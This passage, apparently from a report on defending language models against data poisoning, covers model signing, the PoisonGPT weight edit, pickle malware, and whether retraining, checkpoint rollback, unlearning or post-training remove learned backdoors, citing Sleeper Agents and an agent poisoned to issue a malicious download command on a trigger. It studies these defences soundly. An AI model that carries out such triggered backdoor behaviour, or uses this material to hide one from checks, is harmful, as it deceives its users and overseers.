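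Suppose someone breaks into the download server and changes one of the 13 billion weights. The hash of the file containing that weight no longer matches the manifest, so verification fails. The attacker can write a new manifest with the new hash, but cannot sign it as the developer. The user can discard the file and get a good copy elsewhere without learning what the altered weight did.

If an insider alters the weights after training but before signing, the signature covers the altered file. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible, ideally at the end of training and again at publication, and verifying the signature just before the model loads. An attacker who steals the private key can also sign anything in the developer's name. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces that risk by issuing certificates that soon expire.

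In the second case, the model has learned a backdoor from the poisoned web documents, and nobody breaks in. The developer signs the model in the same five steps. Every hash matches and the signature is valid on every user's computer, because users receive exactly the weights that training produced, including the backdoor.

The signing system is working as intended here. Google (2025) describes its purpose as letting users verify that they have exactly the model the developers created, and they do have that model. CoSAI acknowledges that signing cannot guarantee a model's robustness, which depends on the training process and data.

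If a user removes the backdoor from a downloaded copy of a signed model, the repaired copy fails signature verification, while the backdoored original still passes. CoSAI says whoever modifies a model should sign the result, but other users then have to decide whether they trust that person's repair.

### PoisonGPT, an edited model with a familiar name

*PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes the best-known demonstration of weight tampering. In 2023, their company, Mithril Security, altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon but otherwise behaved normally.

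They needed no poisoned documents. They used Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which changes a fact by adding a correction to one of the tables of numbers (matrices) that make up the weights:

W′ = W + u·vᵀ

W is the original matrix and W′ is the edited one. The method chooses the vector v so that the correction takes effect mainly when the model processes the chosen subject, and the vector u so that the correction pushes the model towards the new answer.

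The company then uploaded the model to Hugging Face from an account called "EleuterAI", with the h missing. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril Security publicly admitted that the model was malicious. Huynh called it "mostly an educational example with little impact", according to the same database.

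Huynh and Hardouin argued that benchmarks would not catch such an edit, because the original and edited models' accuracy differed by only 0.1% on a test called ToxiGen. But ToxiGen is about toxic language, so it had little chance of exposing a false claim about the Moon landing. The result does show that the edit left other behaviour largely intact. One question about the landing would have revealed the edit, though a user would have no particular reason to ask it.

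A user who expected EleutherAI's signature would have rejected the model. But the owner of the misspelled account could have signed it as "EleuterAI", and a user who copied that name into the verification program would have seen a valid signature. Signatures confirm who published a file, so they help only users who know who should have published it.

Anyone with the original weights could also have found the edit by subtracting them from the edited model's weights. The difference should be zero everywhere except in the edited matrix, and restoring that matrix repairs the model completely. But if a model learned a backdoor during pretraining, its developer has no clean version to compare it with.

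### How widely developers sign models

Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer announced the first stable version of the signing software in April 2025, and OpenSSF formalized the signature format that June. The tools are still at an early stage, and the entry for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, labels the software "alpha".

NVIDIA has adopted model signing most fully. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that it has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, has tried signing models automatically when people upload them, which OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes as an experiment and a prototype. Kaggle's version signs with the uploader's identity, which protects the file from then on but doesn't check what the uploader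 did to it beforehand.

Publishers on open sites rarely sign everything in a release, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026). If they sign only the weights, an attacker can still change the template, the text that the software puts around each user's message before the model reads it. The paper's attack exploits such unsigned files and fails if the publisher signs the whole release and the user verifies the signature when running the model.

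### Records of how a model was built

Huynh and Hardouin concluded from PoisonGPT that users cannot tell which data and training program produced a model. Repeating the training would rarely settle the question, because it usually costs too much and randomness in the hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the weights.

A developer can instead publish a signed record of how it made the model. CoSAI calls this a provenance claim, in which a named party attests to the process and inputs used to make the model. Standard formats for such records already exist. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites the CycloneDX bill of materials, which lists a model's components and datasets and is now standardized as ECMA-424.

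*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) notes that verifying a model file does not explain why the model behaves as it does. It proposes storing hashes of the training datasets, before training starts, in a log that nobody can rewrite. In the invented case, storing a 32-byte hash for each of the 10 billion documents would take 320 gigabytes, less than 1% of the size of the text.

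The record would be useful only after someone had identified the 2,500 poisoned documents, since neither it nor the archive's own hashes would have revealed them. A developer with several models could then look up which ones trained on the affected crawl, instead of testing each for a backdoor whose trigger the developer may not know. Companies that built products on those models could do the same if the developer shared the record.

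Users still have to trust that the record is accurate. If a developer leaves out a dataset, the signature on the incomplete list is still valid, and CoSAI's remedy is to trust that developer less in future. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) states that current systems lack an efficient way to tie records of training data cryptographically to the resulting model. Without such a tie, a signed list does not prove that the model was trained on exactly the listed documents.

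### Malicious code in model files

Some model files contain actual malware, and conventional scanning makes sense for these. PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, long saved them by default in a format based on Python's pickle, which can include instructions that run as soon as someone loads the file. The tianpan.co blog post *Sign Your Weights* (2026) reports that in early 2024, the security company JFrog found more than a hundred models on Hugging Face that could run code when loaded. One gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine.

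A scanner can search these files for dangerous instructions, but attackers can evade it. A year later, another security company, ReversingLabs, found malicious files that got past Hugging Face's scanner because they were compressed in an unexpected format. It is safer to avoid pickle altogether. The Safetensors format stores the weights as plain numbers with no instructions to run, and CoSAI notes that an organization can refuse to load pickle files.

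Converting a model to Safetensors removes any malicious code of this kind but leaves a learned backdoor unchanged, because the backdoor consists of the weights' numerical values. The agent that Hu and colleagues poisoned generates its malicious command token by token when the trigger appears, so a scanner cannot find the command as text in the weights file.

Antivirus programs also recognize malware by byte patterns collected from earlier victims, which works because copies of the same malicious program tend to share some bytes. Two developers who train on the same poisoned pages normally start from different random weights, so their final weights differ throughout. Both models may respond to the same trigger, but a byte pattern taken from one would not identify the other.

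### Why there is no patch for a learned fault

Programmers can patch software because a fault usually comes from particular lines of code, which they can rewrite while leaving the rest alone. The weights have no corresponding lines. Training changes them in a long series of small steps, which in the simplest version look like this:

w_(t+1) = w_t − η·g(w_t, B_t)

Here w_t stands for all the weights at step t, B_t for the batch of documents used in that step, g for the gradient calculated from that batch, and η for the step size.

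If the developer had saved the contribution of every poisoned document, subtracting all 2,500 from the final weights would still leave their indirect effects in place. In the formula, each gradient depends on the current weights, and those depend on every earlier step. Once the first poisoned document has changed the weights, every later step differs from the one that clean training would have taken, even if its own batch contains no poison.

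A developer can always remove a backdoor by resetting the weights, as Lukas and Kerschbaum note, but that also destroys everything useful the model has learned. A practical repair must keep most of the model's abilities, so the developer has to test whether the backdoor is gone and how well the model still performs.

A repair is easier to distribute if the model runs only on the developer's own servers. The developer can replace the weights file there, and every user gets the new version with their next request.

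### What suppliers, logs and recovery plans add

Besides guarding files, companies protect themselves by vetting their suppliers, keeping logs and preparing for recovery. These other practices all apply to a model trained on bad data.

*AI Data Security* (2025), official guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also treats data poisoning as a supply-chain problem. The agencies ask organizations to sign datasets on arrival and to record later changes in a signed database where users can add entries but not alter past ones. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the organization should abort the run and look for modifications.

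These steps detect changes made to the data after the crawl. For poison that was already on the page, the guidance relies more on suppliers. It says companies that provide models for others to build on should certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. In the invented case, the developer could truthfully have certified this, because nobody knew about the 2,500 documents.

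Web crawls have no trusted curators and no original version to compare with. The agencies consider it impractical for now to prescribe exact filtering methods, and they advise organizations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it. They also suggest trusting content only if it appears on many websites. For an image and its caption, this forces an attacker to poison many sites. It works less well for detecting backdoors, because an attacker can meet the condition by posting the same trigger in hundreds of comment sections.

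Some of the other advice is poorly suited to backdoors. The guidance recommends adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data, which the model then "forgets". But dilution failed against the pretraining backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested. The guidance also suggests that an abrupt change in a working system's performance points to an attack. A backdoor from pretraining is already present when the model is first deployed, so performance need not change.

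Other official texts cover both kinds of poisoning. The 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, separates data poisoning from model poisoning. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, on robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against attacks including the manipulation of training data and of pretrained components.

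Logs and recovery plans probably help most with learned faults, provided the developer set them up before training. A log of the documents used at each training step shows when poisoned data was first used, and saved checkpoints let the developer return to an earlier version of the model. These measures don't prevent poisoning, but without them the developer may have to retrain from scratch.

### Recalling weights that people have downloaded

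A host can stop further downloads of a bad model, as Hugging Face did with PoisonGPT, but many people may already have a copy. Hive Security reports that a fake version of an OpenAI release on Hugging Face carried password-stealing malware. It showed more than 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, before its removal. That figure is unconfirmed and is a poor guide to how many people ran the file, but it suggests how late a takedown can come.

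Downloaded weights work without any connection to the developer, who cannot delete or update them. The developer can publish the hash of the faulty file so that verification programs refuse to load it. This protects only people who use such a program, and it misses modified versions. If someone has fine-tuned the model or compressed it to run on a laptop, the new file has a different hash but may still contain the backdoor.

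Build records could help to trace these descendants. In what CoSAI calls signature chaining, each derived model has a signed record that identifies the model it came from, so the derived model's owner can find out whether an ancestor was poisoned. But hobbyists who fine-tune models may not keep such records, and someone who wants to use the backdoor will ignore any warning. Users who do respond will still need the developer to produce a replacement.

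## Rolling back, retraining and unlearning

The most direct way to replace a poisoned model is to delete the poisoned documents from the corpus and train a new model on the rest. The deleted documents don't affect the new weights, so the developer doesn't have to work out how the old model stored the backdoor. But training is expensive, and the developer has to find nearly all of the poisoned documents first.

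### What retraining takes

To retrain the model, the developer needs its old corpus, its training code and its post-training data. If it has deleted the corpus and crawls the web again, it may collect new poison. The developer also needs a list of documents to leave out. In the invented case, with 2,500 poisoned documents and a threshold of 250, the list has to include at least 2,251 of them to leave fewer than 250 in the corpus.

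Having some good documents on the list does little harm, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their strict filter. A developer that has traced some of the poison to a few forums can therefore leave out those forums without judging each post.

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token gives the computing needed:

C ≈ 6·P·D

where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 13 billion parameters trained on the illustrative corpus of 10 trillion tokens takes about 7.8 × 10^23 operations. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. The run would then take a thousand chips about 23 days and cost $1.1 million.

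The largest models cost far more because both P and D are larger. A model with a trillion parameters and 24 trillion training tokens would cost $200 million at the same assumed price. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) similarly estimates that a single large training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer also has to repeat post-training, because the earlier post-training adjusted weights that have since been replaced.

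### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Developers save checkpoints during training in case a machine fails. In principle, a developer can go back to the last checkpoint saved before the model was trained on any poisoned documents and repeat only the training that came after it. How much retraining this avoids depends on when the first poisoned document appeared in training.

Suppose the developer shuffled its corpus and trained on it once. If N poisoned documents are spread at random through the run, the k-th of them appears on average at this point:

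position of document k ≈ k/(N + 1)

With the illustrative 2,500 poisoned documents, the first appears on average 0.04% of the way through training (1/2,501). If the developer saved a checkpoint after every 0.1% of training, even the earliest has only about an 8% chance of being clean. Usually the only clean version is the random weights that training started from, and going back to those means retraining from scratch.

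The developer might accept a few poisoned documents and roll back only to the 250th, which appears about 10% of the way through training. It would still have to repeat the other 90%.

Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, built a system for this kind of partial retraining. During the original training, the system records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the step sizes. To delete some examples later, it restores the latest checkpoint saved before any of them were used and repeats the rest of the run, replacing them with blank examples that have zero weight. In a test on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it deleted a random 5% of the examples, and all 2,775,208,960 parameters matched those from a separate run that left the examples out. But the system has the same limit. Abdullah X warns that deleting examples scattered through the run can mean repeating nearly all of it.

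The system also can't help a developer that didn't keep the records. It needs more than the weights, because later training steps also depend on running averages of past gradients. The tests used single graphics chips, whereas a large pretraining run uses thousands. Removing poison doesn't require an exact match, since any good model trained without the poison will do.

Another approach, SISA, splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model trained on it. If the developer had split the illustrative corpus into 100 shards, each would contain about 25 poisoned documents, so removing them would mean retraining all 100 models. However, 25 documents might be too few to plant the backdoor in any of the models. Each model would also learn from only a hundredth of the text, which makes SISA unattractive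 for a large language model.

### Why 250 is only a rough guide

The threshold of 250 comes from models trained with poisoned documents scattered randomly across the whole run. A model rolled back to just before the 250th document has been trained on 249 of them in the first tenth of the run, and the rest of its training will be mostly clean. Clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested, so 249 early documents might do less damage than 249 spread evenly, but nobody has shown that they would be harmless.

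The spacing of the poisoned examples also matters. When Souly and colleagues packed more of them into each batch, the model needed more in total to learn the backdoor. They suspect this is because learning it depends on the number of separate training steps that include poison. In a shuffled corpus of 10 billion documents, a batch will rarely contain more than one of the 2,500 poisoned documents, so almost every one gets its own step, which favours the attacker.

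A partial rollback also tolerates fewer missed documents than full retraining does. Suppose the developer finds 96% of the poison. Full retraining leaves only 100 poisoned documents, too few to install the backdoor. If the developer instead rolls back to just before the 250th poisoned document, the model has already learned from 249, and it will meet about 90 more that the same search missed in the rest of the corpus. The total of 339 is above the illustrative threshold.

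Evidence from fine-tuning suggests that no fixed number of poisoned examples is safe. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found sets of poisoned examples that failed to create a backdoor alone but created a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Using a toy model, they explain that poisoned examples alone can leave it unclear which feature goes with the bad behaviour. The clean examples look the same but lack the trigger, so the model can learn that the trigger is what matters. A developer that tests leftover poison on its own and sees no effect could therefore be wrong about its effect in the full dataset.

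### When the poison came in late

Rolling back takes much less computing if the poison came in during fine-tuning, because the pretrained model is a clean checkpoint and developers normally keep it. They can restore it, leave out the bad data and repeat the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on 100 million tokens takes one hundred-thousandth of the computing needed to pretrain it on 10 trillion.

A developer that suspects a dataset can leave out the whole dataset and use another, so it may not have to identify the poisoned examples. This is useful against an attack like Phantom Transfer, which filters can hardly detect.

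Rolling back saves less if other stages followed the poisoned one, because the developer has to repeat those too. Reinforcement learning can take a lot of compute because the model has to generate many attempts at each task.

Some pretraining poison also arrives late. If all 2,500 poisoned documents came from a crawl added for the last fifth of training, the developer can return to the 80% checkpoint and repeat only that last fifth. The developer needs a record of when it used each document, and it must not have used the same pages earlier.

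### Approximating a retrained model

Machine unlearning tries to produce the model that retraining would have produced, with much less computing. Privacy law created much of the interest, because people can ask a company to delete their data after a model has already learned from it. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step on the unwanted documents and so makes them less probable. Used alone it can wreck the model, so many methods balance two aims:

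minimize L_forget + λ·L_retain

L_forget falls as the model forgets the unwanted documents, L_retain falls as it performs better on the documents worth keeping, and λ sets the balance between the two losses.

For privacy requests, the company knows exactly which data to remove. A developer with a poisoned model usually knows only part of it. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, named this problem corrective unlearning and measured how much of the poison the developer has found with the fraction

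α = |S_f| / |S_m|

where S_m is all the manipulated data and S_f is the part that the developer has identified. The repair should correct the model's behaviour wherever the manipulation affected it, including cases that come only from the undiscovered data, and leave the rest alone.

If α is 1, retraining without S_f is the best possible repair, and an unlearning method can only try to match it with less compute. If α is lower, the remaining data still contains poison, and the retrained model learns from it again.

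Goel and colleagues showed this with image classifiers. They altered 500 images in a collection of 50,000, adding a small white patch in one corner and changing the label to the same wrong class. A model trained on the collection then assigned that class to images with the patch. When they removed 400 of the 500 images and retrained from scratch, the remaining 100 were enough to keep the backdoor working. In the invented case, finding 80% of the poison would leave 500 documents, twice the illustrative threshold.

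One of the unlearning methods they tried, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), worked after they had identified only 50 of the 500 images. For each parameter w_i, it estimates how strongly the identified poison depends on that parameter compared with the remaining data. If this ratio r_i is above a chosen limit, the parameter shrinks:

w_i′ = w_i / (c·r_i)

where c is a constant. The backdoor seems to have depended on a few parameters, some with ratios of around 800. Since all the poisoned images used the same patch, the 50 known ones pointed to the parameters that the other 450 relied on.

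SSD also made the models less accurate on normal images, though, by 8.9 percentage points in one collection and 3.3 in another. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) later improved the method and reported reducing its average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%.

It also failed completely on a different kind of manipulation, in which Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs, so that the model confused the two. No parameter had a ratio above 200, which suggests that the damage was spread over many parameters. A false belief in a language model may be similarly spread out, because the model learns facts about Texas from many honest pages as well as the poisoned ones. If so, this kind of unlearning would work better on backdoors than on false beliefs, but the experiments did not include language models.

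The result with 50 images may also not carry over to practice, because Goel and colleagues picked them at random from the full set of poisoned images. In the illustrative corpus, a developer would have to inspect about 200 million random documents to find 50 poisoned ones. In practice, it would search for a known trigger or website and miss poisoned documents that used another. Unlearning from the documents it found might remove one backdoor and leave a second intact.

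### Unlearning when all the poison is known

Unlearning may fail even with a complete list of the poisoned examples. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods, giving them every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. The tests used an image classifier and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. In most tests, 1.5% of the training data was poisoned.

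The attack on the language model altered reviews containing a chosen word, such as "Disney", so that the model gave the attacker's answer when that word appeared. None of the methods tested on this attack removed its effect. Poison that made the image classifier mislabel particular pictures was similarly hard to remove. Methods that reduced the effect of one attack often failed on another, or on the other model.

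The methods did better against poison intended to lower the image classifier's accuracy in general:

| Repair | Accuracy, 750 poisoned images | Accuracy, 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Further training on the clean images | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which imitates the old model except on the poison | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
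| Resetting and retraining the last layers | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent on the poisoned images | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Further training on the clean images recovered most of the lost accuracy, while gradient ascent reduced the model's accuracy to that of random guessing among ten classes. The best of these repairs usually failed against the attacks on particular pictures, so a model can return to nearly normal accuracy and still do what the attacker wants.

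Pawelczyk and colleagues also showed that a weak test can hide the failure. The usual check for unlearning tests whether an outsider can tell that a document was in the training data, and most of the methods appeared to work by that measure. The researchers then added faint random noise to some training examples and checked whether the model's gradients still correlated with that noise after unlearning. In one test, the correlation score fell from 0.346 to 0.234, while a model with no trace of the noise would score about zero.

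The researchers suggest two reasons why further training on clean data may not undo the poisoning. The first is that poison moves the weights further than the same amount of ordinary data does, so 10% of the original computing may be too little to move them back. The second is that poison may move the weights at right angles to the gradients of the clean data. Clean training would then move them in other directions and hardly reverse the change, which would help explain why it restored general accuracy without removing the more specific attacks. The researchers found support for both ideas in much simpler models, so it is unclear how well they apply to large language models.

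The result is strong evidence against relying on these eight methods, but it covers only one small language model and poison introduced during fine-tuning. The 10% limit was also generous for large models, since a tenth of a $200 million training run is $20 million.

### Newer results on language models

Later research partly supports the pessimistic view. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on image classifiers and found that results varied greatly with the type of poisoning, even though the tests assumed that the developer had identified all the poison. *Position* (2026), a paper on what "unlearning" should mean for language models, still cites Pawelczyk and colleagues as evidence that existing methods often leave the poisoned behaviour in place.

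Gradient ascent has since worked better in at least one language task. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), poisoning 10% of the data used to fine-tune text-summarizing models changed how much the summaries copied from the source text. The defence used influence estimates to find the poisoned examples and applied gradient ascent to them, which largely reversed the change. An alternative that found the examples with a different influence method recovered about two thirds of the original behaviour, and retraining recovered all of it.

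In those tests, unlearning took 14 minutes, plus another 14 to estimate the influence of the examples, while retraining took 18. Unlearning also repaired the model only partially, so there is little reason to use it when retraining is that quick. It could save much more time on a pretrained model, but poison would make up far less than 10% of that model's data and be harder to trace.

A more promising approach uses old checkpoints without going back to them. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, estimate what the bad documents did to the weights and subtract it:

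1. They take a checkpoint from before the model saw the documents, with weights θ_0.
2. They fine-tune that checkpoint on the bad documents alone and get new weights θ_1.
3. They subtract the difference, multiplied by a chosen strength α, from the finished model's weights θ.

θ_repaired = θ − α·(θ_1 − θ_0)

The finished model keeps what it learned after the checkpoint, except for whatever the subtraction damages. Rezaei and colleagues can limit that damage by also fine-tuning the checkpoint on a sample of good documents and adding the resulting change to the finished model. They use an old checkpoint because the finished model has already been trained on the bad documents, so training it on them again gives a poorer estimate of their effect.

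Unlearning that uses a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the bad documents reportedly often beat other unlearning methods. This included results on RESTOR, a benchmark that trains a model on false statements about well-known subjects and then tests whether it recovers the facts, which makes it relevant to belief manipulation. The method worked even with checkpoints from hundreds of billions of tokens before the bad documents. But the benchmarks contain no backdoors, and their bad documents were introduced during fine-tuning or a late extra stage of pretraining.

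If the poison is shuffled throughout pretraining, there may be no suitable checkpoint. In the invented case, the first poisoned document appears after about 4 billion of 10 trillion tokens, when the model can barely write. A checkpoint taken 1% of the way through training would have been trained on only about 25 of the 2,500 poisoned documents. That may be close enough to clean for the subtraction to work, but the published tests don't cover it.

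*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) proposes a similar subtraction that needs only a small set of corrupted examples to stand in for the rest, not the training data itself. The method estimates the direction in which these examples move the weights, then moves the weights the opposite way. The paper reports success against both backdoor triggers and random labelling errors. It also notes that the corruption's direction overlaps somewhat with what the model learned from good data, so a larger subtraction risks removing useful knowledge.

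These newer methods all work directly from bad examples, which fits the argument by Pawelczyk and colleagues that clean data alone doesn't move the weights in the right direction. The methods are a reason to keep testing unlearning on language models, particularly for false beliefs and for poison introduced late in training. For a backdoor from pretraining, retraining is still safer if the developer can find nearly all of the poison.

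### Choosing between them

| What the developer knows | Poison from one late stage | Poison spread through pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the poisoned documents | Return to the checkpoint before that stage and repeat it without them | Retrain from scratch without them |
| Some of them | Return to the same checkpoint and leave out the whole dataset they came from | Retrain without every suspect source, or try corrective unlearning |
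| Only the bad behaviour | Repeat the late stages with other data, if the earlier checkpoint behaves normally | Try a repair that doesn't need the documents |

The choice between retraining and unlearning is hardest for a developer that has found only some of the poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus. Retraining could cost millions of dollars and produce the same backdoor. Unlearning costs less to try, but it may damage the model, and the best evidence that it works with a partial list of the poisoned data comes from image classifiers. It makes sense to spend money on the search first, because every additional poisoned document found improves both options.

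A developer that is about to train its next model anyway can remove the poisoned data from the new training set at little extra cost. It then needs unlearning only to keep the current model usable until the new one is ready, and it can accept a less thorough repair if it also restricts what the current model is allowed to do.

If the developer can't identify any of the poisoned documents, it can still train the model further on data it trusts. This takes much less compute than starting again, and developers already do a lot of further training when they turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

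## Whether ordinary further training removes the poison

Post-training might remove poison by accident, because turning a model into an assistant changes weights throughout the model. If those changes overwrote the backdoor, the developer would not have to find the trigger or any of the poisoned documents. Post-training data is also easier to keep clean than a web crawl because there is much less of it.

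Post-training usually has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and a reward makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

### Why clean examples may not touch a backdoor

All three stages adjust the model using the prompts in their own data. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of preference training, shows what this means for a backdoor. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimizes

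loss = −log σ(β·[log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))])

Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and π_ref is that probability before this stage began. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close π stays to π_ref. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one.

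If no training prompt contains the trigger, the loss does not measure how the model responds to it. Training can still weaken the backdoor, but only as a side effect of changing weights that the backdoor shares with normal answers. Experiments are needed to measure how large that effect is.

### Sleeper Agents and four kinds of poison

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and others gave models backdoors that survived standard safety training on clean data. This is a good reason not to assume that post-training cleans a model. However, the researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning pretrained models on large amounts of malicious data, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have that kind of access.

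Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They tested four attacks, each on separate models, then trained those models further on clean data with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. An attack counted as persistent if the finished chatbot behaved measurably differently from an unpoisoned one.

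| What the poison taught | Trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Repeating the private text in its prompt | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in harmful answers |
| Preferring a product or a false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

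The gibberish attack was the strongest, and it still persisted when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001% of the tokens.

The outcome of the attack involving harmful requests is less clear. Safety training may have overwritten it, but the trigger still changed the models' answers, often making them incoherent. The researchers suggest that their models were too weak to learn the full behaviour, having been trained on only about 5% of the data used for the original versions. If so, the result shows little about whether post-training would remove such a backdoor from a more capable model.

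### A backdoor that survived an agent's post-training

The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted had to survive more training than this. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text with 0.1% poison. The poison tied the malicious download command to the rare string of punctuation marks in one version and to the file path containing a company's name in the other.

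They then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data. Supervised fine-tuning made five passes through about 150,000 examples, including command-line tasks, general instructions and safe replies to harmful requests. DPO used 9,369 pairs of answers about safety, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks. For the largest model, these three stages together took about 6% as much computing as pretraining, based on the chip-hours listed in the paper.

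The researchers tested each trigger on about 1,000 new prompts and gave the agent 32 attempts at each. The table shows the share of prompts on which at least one attempt contained the malicious command, averaged over three training runs:

| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
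| File path, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| File path, 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the attack work better. A pretrained model rarely produces a proper command because it doesn't know the chat format that the tests use. Fine-tuning taught the model to act as an agent, and it then acted on what the poison had taught it. The two later training stages hardly changed how often the attack succeeded with the file path, and lowered its success with the rare string only slightly.

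The runs behind these averages differed widely. With the file path, the three finished 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, although only the random seed differed in their training. The 4-billion-parameter models were more consistent, at 87.9% to 96.7%.

Allowing 32 attempts also makes the attack look more reliable than it is for a single request. On a single attempt, the largest finished model issued the command 50.9% of the time with the file path and 1.8% of the time with the rare string. The generous measure is reasonable for an attacker who needs only one success among many users. But if every attempt with the rare string had the same independent 1.8% chance, the share of prompts with at least one success would be

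1 − (1 − 0.018)^32 ≈ 44%

The measured share was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of prompts. On most of the other prompts, the agent behaved normally all 32 times despite the trigger.

The poisoned models otherwise looked normal. On five standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. As finished agents, they began with the right command on 67.2% of ordinary test tasks, compared with 64.6% without poisoning. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and the unpoisoned models never produced it.

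The largest model had learned a general rule about file paths containing the company's name, so paths that were not in the poison also worked. After supervised fine-tuning, these new paths worked on 92.0% of prompts, and paths from the poison worked on 92.2%.

### Stated rules and imitated conversations

Hu and colleagues wrote the poison in two forms. One imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command, much like Zhang and colleagues' poison. The other was ordinary technical prose that stated the rule as a fact. All the attack success rates given so far for these agents are for the prose form. With imitated conversations, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on only 3.2% of prompts with the file path, given the same 32 attempts, and almost never with the rare string.

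The researchers' explanation is that imitated conversations teach the model a way of responding. Post-training, which also consists largely of conversations, overwrites this by teaching other responses to similar messages. Prose teaches the model something more like knowledge, which clean examples never contradict and which the model can use once it has learned to act as an agent. This agrees with earlier research they cite, in which models acted on invented facts from their training documents.

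That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The prose came in 50 writing styles and the conversations in 20, so the rule appeared in more varied contexts in the prose. The conversations also had almost no effect at any stage in tests that used the agent's own chat format. The models may never have learned the backdoor well from them, leaving little for post-training to overwrite. Testing the pretrained models in the chat formats that the poison imitated would help settle whether they had learned it.

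The comparison still matters for screening, because a filter that removes anything resembling a fake chat log from a developer's web data would miss the more durable form of poison.

### Smaller amounts of poison

When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the attack was more successful on larger models, for both triggers. Hu and colleagues expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, although they could not afford to train a model above 4 billion parameters.

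Some of the smaller experiments fit this trend badly. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens issued the command on 20.8% of prompts after all its post-training, compared with 0.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The larger model was trained on two and a half times as much text, so dilution might explain the difference. Each figure also comes from one run, and runs vary a lot. The size trend is therefore well supported only at the highest poisoning rate.

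With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent had a success rate of 1.4% in a single run, which is equivalent to 0.07% of individual attempts, or about one in 1,400. The agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so a very weak backdoor probably survived.

All five runs with 250 documents scored zero, at every size and for both triggers. They already scored zero when supervised fine-tuning ended, so the models may never have learned the backdoor. The invented case uses 250 documents as an illustrative threshold. Souly and colleagues measured that figure in pretrained models poisoned to produce gibberish, so it is a poor guide to what remains in a finished agent.

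### A false belief that faded

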